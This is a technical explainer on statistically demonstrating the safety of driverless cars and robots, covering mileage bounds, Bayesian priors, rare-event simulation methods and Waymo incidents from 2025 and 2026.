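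The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

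*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial distribution. For their other estimates, Kalra and Paddock used the Gaussian approximation only where they expected more than 30 events.

A robotaxi fleet can now drive 275 million miles in under three years, but a company builds a fleet of that size only after release, and it changes the software as the miles accumulate. Waymo, for example, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*.

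### When failures have occurred

Every failure raises the upper bound. The figures below use the Poisson distribution and 95% confidence.

| Events observed | Upper bound after *n* hours | Hours needed to show 10⁻⁷ per hour | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47 million | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63 million | 7.2 years |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105 million | 12 years |
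| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 170 million | 19 years |

For a fixed number of trials that each pass or fail, the equivalent is the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the failure probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a small chance of occurring, such as 5% or 10%. Statisticians call it exact because it holds for any number of trials.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (*CORE-RL*, 2026) applied the bound to control programs that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. They ran each program 10,000 times on a simulated robot and counted a run as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or exceeded a safety limit. Counting both matters because one program for a four-legged robot failed its task in only 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%.

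A program passed if the 90% upper confidence bound on its failure probability was no more than 5%. A program with no failures needed at least 45 runs to pass. The minimum was 77 runs with one failure, 306 with 10, and 2,275 with 100.

A developer who tests many conditions and reports an ordinary confidence bound for the best one overstates the evidence. In one study, researchers tested each program for a simulated car under nine levels of noise. They used a stricter confidence level for each bound so that all nine would hold together with 90% confidence. One program failed in 4.6% of its runs and was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. If the researchers had tested only one noise level, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the program would have passed.

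GS and colleagues also suggest saving effort by adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. But the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. A program that truly fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing at 45 runs. If the tester continues after a failure and checks again at 77, the total chance of a wrong pass rises to 14.5%, and each further check raises it more. A tester who wants to stop early should use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks.

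### What a prior belief buys

A 95% confidence level means that a vehicle with a failure rate at the limit would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that this vehicle has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To calculate that probability, an analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results using Bayes' theorem.

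Choosing a prior for convenience can be misleading. A uniform prior treats every probability of a fatal crash per mile from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the mileage required with this prior is almost exactly the RAND figure. But the prior also implies, before any testing, a 50% chance that the car will have a fatal crash at least once every two miles on average.

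The paper's alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, which one of its authors, Lorenzo Strigini, and others have developed over many years. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Many priors fit that statement. The assessor finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car's safety after the test, and reports that confidence.

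With no deaths, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the target rate ε and the remaining 10% just above the limit *p*. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the car meets the limit are

$$\text{odds}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

where θ is the prior confidence. At θ = 0.9 the odds start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to roughly double the odds. With the human death rate as the limit, this takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. At θ = 0.1 the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement is 476 million miles.

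The result is sensitive to θ. At 80% prior confidence, the requirement is about 144 million miles, twice as much as at 90%. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road test. The developer therefore benefits from a high θ, so an independent assessor should decide what value the evidence supports.

Ordinary road testing can't provide that evidence. A car 100 times as safe as a human driver would have about one death per nine billion miles, and demonstrating this would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple backup system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, along with simulation and the record of similar systems. They accept that nobody may be able to justify so strict a target. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026)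 recommend formal procedures for questioning experts, which make the experts' judgements open to inspection but don't produce a single correct number. They also advise repeating the calculation with other defensible values.

A strong prior also makes each failure add more to the testing required. Suppose 43 people die and the developer wants to claim a rate 20% below the human one. RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles, but the conservative method with θ = 0.9 requires 79 billion. Deaths are so unlikely at the target rate that each one is strong evidence against the belief that the car has reached it.

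Missing detail in the logs can hide this effect. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that allows or blocks a driverless car's planned moves. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe move or allowing a dangerous one. In one of their cases, the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never make one of these two types of error. A single error of that type then suggests that the monitor isn't good, and in the worst case no number of later successes restores 95% confidence. If the log records only "one failure", an assessor using the same method would conclude that later successes can restore that confidence. Leaving out the type of failure therefore makes the result more optimistic, even though the method is supposed to be conservative.

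### Clustered failures

All these calculations treat each hour or encounter as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace this assumption with a model in which a failure can make another failure more likely. If *x* is the overall probability of failure and *r* is the probability that one failure follows another, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

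$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-r)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of encounters. If the failures are independent, it has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 encounters without failing, so 300 encounters without a failure are good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. But suppose failures come in runs that average 100 encounters, perhaps because low winter sun blinds the camera for weeks, so that *r* is 0.99. The robot then has a 96% chance of getting through all 300 without failing.

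Clustering can make a longer record without failures less convincing. Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for an assessor who is not certain that the trials are independent. As successes accumulate, this confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a long spell of easy conditions becomes a better explanation than a low failure rate. A developer can limit the problem by testing across seasons and districts and by counting each spell of low sun as one trial, as with the six storms earlier.

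### New software

A software update may change the failure rate, so Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates. Strictly applied, this restriction would mean restarting the mileage count several times a year. Zhao and colleagues offer a less drastic rule for a developer who has reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one.

In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is only 99% sure of that, the new version must drive about 19 million miles itself, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor has no separate prior for the new version, only the belief that it is probably no worse. So the old mileage is useful only if the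 assessor can justify being nearly certain that the update made the system no worse. Rerunning every recorded failure on the new version helps, but an update can create faults in situations the old version handled easily.

The update affects other evidence less. Counts of flooded kerbs or running children from fixed cameras and drones remain valid because they measure conditions in the town. Counts from the robots' own logs are less likely to remain valid, since the conditions a robot meets depend partly on how it drives. Tests of a separate emergency brake still apply if the update changes neither the brake nor the situations in which it has to act.

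### Test conditions that differ from the deployment

An upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes applies to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a fleet completes 30 million hours without a fatal crash, and roads are flooded for one hour in every 100,000. The record contains only 300 flooded hours, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of one fatal crash per 100 hours in floods. In a deployment where floods are ten times as common, floods alone could cause 10⁻⁶ fatal crashes per hour, ten times the limit the fleet appeared to have met.

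Small differences in the sensors can matter as much. In the *CORE-RL* experiments, one program that steered a robot to a goal failed in 2.9% of runs with perfect measurements and in 38.9% of runs with random errors scaled to 5% of each measurement's range.

### Dangers nobody has recorded

The methods so far put a limit on the rate of an event the developer has thought to count. A deployment also contains conditions that nobody has listed. Their total frequency is easy to estimate with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

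Suppose the robots' logs contain 10,000 encounters with unusual conditions, which analysts have sorted into types such as "fallen branch" and "mobility scooter". Of these types, 40 appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is

$$\frac{\text{types seen once}}{\text{total encounters}}=\frac{40}{10{,}000}=0.4\%$$

We can see why by removing one encounter at random. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if that encounter was the sole example, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters.

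If the 10,000 encounters took 12,000 hours, the robots should meet new types about 3.3 times per 1,000 hours. If a robot responds unsafely to one new type in 1,000, new types alone would cause 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe responses per hour, 33 times a limit of 10⁻⁷. The one in 1,000 is a guess, because the estimate covers how often new types appear, not how dangerous they are. The estimate also depends on how analysts sort encounters into types. If they list "fallen oak branch" and "fallen pine branch" separately, they will find more types that appear only once, which raises the estimate.

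Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that surprises may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a large share of them come from a great many very rare types. Developers usually improve a system by fixing each surprise as it appears. If surprises are heavy-tailed, this barely reduces their rate, because each type seldom recurs.

In each of two hypothetical towns, robots meet one surprise per 1,000 hours, and developers fix every type they see. One town has 10 types of surprise and the other has 10,000. After 30,000 hours, the robots have met about 30 surprises in either town. In the town with 10 types, the developers have probably seen nearly all of them, and the rate of new surprises has fallen by 95%, compared with 0.3% in the other town.

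Developers can use logs to help check whether the possibility Koopman describes applies. In the town with 10 types, just one or two of the 30 surprises would be the only example of their type, while in the other town almost all would be. But developers can learn little from 30 surprises about types that occur once in a billion hours, which may matter most if they are severe.

A robot that stops for anything solid in its path will stop for a fallen piano, even if it doesn't recognise the piano. But this rule won't help it detect a flooded kerb, which looks like flat ground, or follow a police officer's hand signal.

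Another option is for the system to detect unfamiliar conditions while it operates and switch to something safer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such methods and uses road signs to illustrate the cases they must detect. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples. The car may also have failed to learn a sign because developers tuned its training for the best overall score.

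A detector can miss an unfamiliar condition or raise a false alarm, and testers can't measure how often it misses conditions they haven't imagined. A dangerous input can also look ordinary. After an alarm, the system needs a safe response, which may be harder to provide than the alarm. Stopping is usually safe for a robot on a pavement, but a car that stops in an intersection creates a new danger.

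### Known conditions that troubled released robotaxis

Waymo's experience in 2025 and 2026 shows that conditions familiar to human drivers, such as stopped school buses, dark traffic lights and flooded roads, can cause trouble for self-driving cars.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA described a robotaxi that came out of a side street and passed a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, given how far the fleet had driven.

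Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions. Waymo validated a software fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had complained that the updates weren't working. Government Technology quotes the district's account of a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed was still in the road. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents for the federal government, is examining the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the whole fleet had the fix.

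A hundred million miles was a poor measure of experience here, because miles driven at night or during school holidays include almost no stopped school buses. The relevant number is how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. To show that the fix had reduced illegal passes to below one in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 encounters with no illegal passes, across a realistic mix of street layouts.

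The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused problems for Waymo because of its scale. A substation fire cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, and Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections. The company suspended its service. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops but occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo said that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it attributed the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

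If the 7,000 successes at dark signals were independent trials, they would suggest a failure rate below one in 2,300, but they all happened during a single power cut. A system that can handle one dark signal may still fail when hundreds of cars need confirmation at once, and only another large outage, or a simulation of one, would test that. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross affected intersections more decisively.

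On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but injured nobody. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, the oldest from March 2022.

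As an interim remedy on the day of the incident, Waymo reduced its cars' exposure to flooding by using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It also suspended service in San Antonio for a time, according to Transport Topics, and began work on further software safeguards.

The approach depends on predicting where water will collect. Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain reached the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. But The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere in the city before the company paused the service at about 11 a.m. An operator can use a storm forecast to predict which hours will be dangerous, but to keep its cars out of the water, it also needs to know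 which drains will overflow on each street.

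## How can simulation measure failures too rare to wait for?

In a simulator, a developer can flood any street and crash as often as necessary without hurting anyone. But dangerous conditions are as rare in a faithful simulation of a town as in the town itself, so most of the computing time goes to uneventful trips.

### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest method, known as Monte Carlo simulation, draws scenarios at their natural frequency and counts the failures. Suppose the delivery robot hits someone in one delivery in a million. After *N* simulated deliveries, the typical error in the estimate of its collision probability *p*, as a fraction of *p*, is

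$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

Reducing this error to 10% when *p* is 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁸ runs, which produce about 100 collisions. At one second per run, a single computer would need just over three years. The number of runs grows as 1/*p*, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) notes, so measurement takes ten times as long for a robot with a tenth of the collision probability.

### Importance sampling

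Importance sampling, which over-tests dangerous scenarios and then corrects for it, can cut this cost enormously. Let *f(x)* be 1 if the robot fails in scenario *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *P(x)* be the natural probability of the scenario and *q(x)* the probability with which the tester draws it. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$p=\sum_x f(x)\,P(x)=\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

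The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*. The tester can therefore estimate *p* by running *N* such scenarios and giving each failure a weight:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,f(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

A failure in a scenario that the simulation produces 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as *q* can produce every scenario in which the robot fails.

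Suppose all the robot's collisions happen when a child runs out from behind a parked van under a low sun. Such an encounter occurs in one delivery in 100,000, and the robot hits the child in one encounter in ten, which gives the overall rate of 10⁻⁶. The tester draws half the runs from these encounters and half from ordinary deliveries. The encounters then come up about 50,000 times as often as they naturally would, so each one gets a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

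About one run in 20 ends in a collision, so the tester should see about 95 collisions in 1,900 runs. The estimated collision probability is then 95 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,900, or 10⁻⁶. Its relative error is √(0.95 / (0.05 × 1,900)), or 10%. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

The saving is possible because the tester already knew where the failures were and how often the robot would meet that situation. The 10⁻⁵ is the exposure figure, which describes how often the situation arises, and the simulator measures only the probability of failure when it does. If low-sun encounters are three times as common as assumed, the estimate will be a third of the true value, and the simulation results won't show the error.

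*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the ideal *q*, which draws only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing *p*. Testers instead approximate it from failures they have already found, which requires many examples, according to the survey.

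### A region that nobody found

Suppose the robot has another weakness that nobody has noticed. In one delivery in 100,000, a cyclist overtakes it in heavy rain, and one time in ten it swerves into the cyclist. This raises the true collision rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester runs the same 1,900 scenarios, of which about 950 are ordinary deliveries. The chance that at least one of these includes a collision with a cyclist is about one in 1,000. So in 99.9% of such campaigns, the tester will report a rate of about 10⁻⁶, half the true one, with an apparent error of 10%.

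In the remaining campaigns, the collision with the cyclist has a weight of 2, because the tester drew ordinary deliveries at half their natural frequency. That collision raises the estimate to about 10⁻³, some 500 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but a developer who runs the campaign only once will probably get an underestimate.

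Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that a simulation can underestimate the probability of failure even in a very simple case. A system fails if a random quantity that follows a bell curve is either very high or very low, and the tester samples only around the high values. The estimate settles on the probability of the high failures alone, and the tester can't detect the error from the spread of the results.

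The underestimate can be far worse than a factor of two. If the system fails above 4 standard deviations or below −3, a tester who samples around 4 will report a rate about 44 times too low, because each sample has only about a one in a trillion chance of falling below −3.

A few thousand ordinary runs would expose that mistake, because values below −3 naturally occur about once in 740 draws. This is a good reason to include some ordinary runs in every campaign, but they protect only against fairly common failures. By the rule of three, 950 ordinary deliveries without an unexpected collision show only that the rate of such collisions is below about 0.3%, a bound 3,000 times the rate the tester reported.

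### Certifying an upper bound

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound that holds even if the tester has missed some failures. DNV, the assurance company where one of them works, summarises the procedure as "find, target, certify" in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

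1. **Find.** The tester starts with a set of conditions that a simplified model rates as safe, and looks for failures among them in a more realistic simulator. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested point, serves as a cheap stand-in for the simulator. The next test is usually at a point that is close to the predicted boundary between success and failure, or where the prediction is very uncertain. Occasionally it is at a random point, in case there are failures elsewhere.
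2. **Target.** The tester draws a shape around the predicted failures. A share α of the new runs comes from inside this shape and the rest from the natural distribution. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Because it always includes natural draws, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).
3. **Certify.** The tester calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from the weighted results.

The bound is

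$$\epsilon=\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)}$$

Here Z̄ is the weighted estimate, V̂ is the variance of the weighted results, and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. The middle term shrinks as the targeting improves. The last term, which depends only on the tester's settings, allows for failures that the targeting has missed.

Dietrich and colleagues first tested the method on a car with adaptive cruise control following another car. They calculated the set of safe distances and speeds assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s². The true failure probability, from 10⁸ plain runs, was 0.00845. Ten times as many runs cut the gap between the bound and this figure about tenfold with importance sampling, but only about threefold with plain sampling and a standard binomial bound.

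They also simulated a small quadrotor drone, which had to climb above 0.92 metres within a second and then stay between that height and 1.5 metres. Its state has twelve dimensions, and the Gaussian process missed some failures. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the importance-sampling bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. The importance-sampling bound is closer, but few release decisions would depend on the difference.

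Both systems failed about 1% of the time, which plain simulation can measure easily. For rare failures, the last term of the bound limits how low the bound can go. With the quadrotor settings, that term is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound could not fall below that value even for a drone that never failed.

In the low-sun example, with 1,900 runs and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.9%. The bound is therefore valid whether or not the tester knows about the cyclists, but it is thousands of times too high to be useful. If low sun is the robot's only weakness, the method would need about 17 million runs to bring the bound down to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while six million plain runs with the ordinary binomial bound would have a better than even chance of doing so. The method can estimate the probability of a very rare failure with relatively few runs, but it needs many more to certify that the probability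 is low, because only the natural draws guard against a region that the Gaussian process missed.

To certify a rate of 10⁻⁶ from a few thousand runs, a developer needs another reason to believe that the search found every dangerous region. Arief and colleagues get one by assuming that if a condition causes a failure, every more extreme condition does too. Under this assumption, a neural network can learn a region that is certain to contain all the failures, and the probability of that region is an upper bound on the failure rate. The assumption is plausible for the gap left by a car cutting in, since a smaller gap is harder to handle, but less plausible for a camera system that misclassifies one shade of grey as road.

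DNV notes that the guarantee also depends on how well the simulator represents the system and on whether the natural distribution is right. An error in the exposure figures therefore makes the bound wrong.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't require the tester to know where the failures are. It requires a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian. The tester runs ordinary scenarios and keeps the tenth with the smallest gaps. Small random changes to these produce new scenarios that are at least as close, and the tester again keeps the closest tenth. The failure probability is the product of the shares:

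$$p=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L\mid F_{L-1})$$

Here *F*₁ to *F*_L are increasingly close approaches, with *F*_L a collision. If each share is about 0.1, six stages reach 10⁻⁶. If the runs were independent, a 10% error would require about 5,400 per stage, or roughly 32,000 in all. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that the computation needed grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so measuring a robot that is ten times safer takes about one more stage instead of ten times as many runs.

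In practice the runs in the later stages are variations on one another, so each adds less information and the tester needs more of them. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, also warn that when a system can fail in several different ways, the runs may become trapped around one of them and give an inaccurate result. If the robot often passes close to children but seldom to cyclists, the early stages may keep only scenarios with children, and the estimate will then omit collisions with cyclists. To prevent this, Kanjilal and Bect choose the stages so that runs survive in several directions.

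### Searching for failures is different from measuring their rate

According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of black-box testing, a tester may want to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate how often the system fails. Finding any failure is often too easy to be informative. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid.

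Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A program controlled the disturbances in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, and used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to find the most probable sequence of events ending in a near collision. Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The same comparison could show whether a software update has introduced new failures.

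The probability of the most likely failure is a poor guide to the overall failure rate. Suppose one robot can fail in only one way, with probability 10⁻⁸, and another can fail in 10,000 ways, each with probability 10⁻⁹. The first robot's most likely failure is ten times as probable as the second's, but the second robot fails 1,000 times as often overall. The number of failures the program finds is also a poor guide, because it depends on how extensive the search was.

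A developer can still use the search results to decide where to concentrate samples in importance sampling. A search that found the cyclists would have prevented the underestimate in the earlier example.

### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Drawing more low-sun encounters is fairly easy. Sampling drives through traffic this way is much harder, because other road users make new decisions many times a second and the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all those decisions. If 100 decisions each have a weight of 0.9 or 1.1, the product can be anywhere from about 0.00003 to nearly 14,000. A few drives with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

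*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used importance sampling to estimate the accident probability of OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addressed the problem of multiplying weights by interfering as little as possible. Its simulated cars behave like human drivers nearly all the time, and one selected car becomes more likely to do something dangerous only at critical moments.

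Suppose a driver in the next lane would naturally cut in dangerously one time in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Cutting in multiplies the weight of the drive by 0.001, and not cutting in multiplies it by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. All other decisions keep a weight of 1.

The cars learned when to drive dangerously through reinforcement learning. Ordinary training failed because crashes were so rare that the program learned almost nothing from the data. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the moments that posed no danger, over 99% of the total, and trained on the rest.

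For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the method needed an average of 91,000 simulated drives to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, compared with 190 million for plain simulation. On test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones, the method reached the same precision with 156 drives on a highway course and 117 on an urban course, compared with 25 million and 21 million for plain testing.

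One version of the training underestimated the crash rate because the simulated cars gathered their training data with the same behaviour they were learning, which skewed what they learned. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had also run 234 million plain drives for comparison. A developer who adopts the method to avoid plain drives won't have that check. The track results deserve caution for the same reason. In only 156 drives, a type of crash that the simulated cars never learned to provoke would almost certainly not appear.

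### A two-part test of an open-source driving system

The same research group later turned the method into a test that outsiders could apply to any driverless car without seeing its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving exam, and a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate.

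*Part II* applies the test to Autoware.Universe, a free driving system popular with researchers. The test ran in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, in daylight and good weather with a speed limit of 30 mph. The simulator gave Autoware the location of every other road user, so the results cover its driving decisions but not its perception.

The competency test covers 14 situations, and the related crash types account for 63% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. The researchers graded each possible case by how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve, compared with what human drivers do. They left out trivial and impossible cases and ran each of the remaining 783 three times. The car failed a situation if it collided in any run.

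Autoware passed six situations, including cut-ins, traffic lights and pedestrians on a crosswalk. It failed the other eight:

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Other vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Other vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
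| Car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Other vehicle turns right into the car's path | 72 | 3% |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, so the percentages are not crash rates. To turn them into a rate for a particular town, an analyst would need to know how often each case occurs there. Autoware hit no pedestrians on crosswalks but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere, so it would be much more dangerous in a district where people often cross outside crosswalks.

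In the roundabout test, Autoware collided in every run of two cases that the researchers had graded as low-risk. It entered the shared stretch of road ahead of the other vehicle, then braked almost to a halt, and the other vehicle hit it from behind. The bound of Arief and colleagues assumes that failure becomes more likely as conditions become more extreme, which may not hold for failures of this kind.

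For the Driving Intelligence Test, researchers first simulated ordinary traffic. Each simulated human driver has a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and they adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the types of crash matched local records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data, though the match is close partly because of this tuning.

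The simulator then makes the traffic more dangerous. At each moment it rates every possible manoeuvre of every nearby vehicle:

$$\text{criticality}=P(\text{manoeuvre})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{manoeuvre})$$

The vehicle with the highest total becomes more likely to make its dangerous manoeuvres, and the weights correct for this afterwards.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Importance sampling is hardly needed for a rate that high, because plain simulation would have produced about ten crashes in the same number of laps if each lap were a mile long. A car as safe as a human driver would crash about once in 330,000 miles, so it would be a much harder test of the method.

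The laps also revealed problems that the researchers had not been looking for:

- When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck, but only if the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.
- When it had right of way, Autoware didn't slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which caused several crashes.
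- At a green light, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to let a car pass that was facing a red light. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation that the manual already mentioned.

The method may be worse at finding faults like the first and third. The formula takes the probability of a crash from a model of how a human driver would respond, so the simulator concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers. If Autoware fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, the tester may see that failure only about as often as in plain simulation.

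The researchers also ran demonstrations on the real Mcity track, using a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. A robotic platform carried a dummy vehicle that turned left in front of the car in five cases, and a dummy child that crossed the road outside a crosswalk in five others. The car passed all ten. This is weak evidence, because a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of passing them all.

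A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove laps among virtual vehicles and, as in the simulation, crashed in several ways. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The Lincoln had a full set of cameras and other sensors, but the researchers again gave Autoware the exact positions of the other vehicles.

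## How are simulated estimates calibrated against the real world?

A simulator can give a precise failure rate that is wrong for the real machine. Its physics or sensor models may be inaccurate, its simulated people may not behave like real people, or it may present dangerous conditions more or less often than they occur in the deployment. A developer needs different evidence to detect each error.

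### Wrong physics, wrong people and wrong frequencies

A developer can check the simulator's physics and sensor models by running the same trial in the simulator and on the real machine. If the delivery robot stops short of a dummy child in the simulator but hits it on a real wet pavement, the simulated wheels may grip too well, or the simulated camera images may be too clear.

Tests with dummies don't show how real people move, so the developer also has to compare simulated people with recordings of real ones. *RADE* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator with an adjustable level of risk, compares simulated distances between vehicles and the way simulated drivers yield at a roundabout with real data. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a broader test, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator continues a recorded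 traffic scene 32 times, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), and scores well if the real outcome is probable based on those continuations. Thirty-two continuations are enough to show whether simulated cars brake too gently, but too few to show whether they crash once in a million miles.

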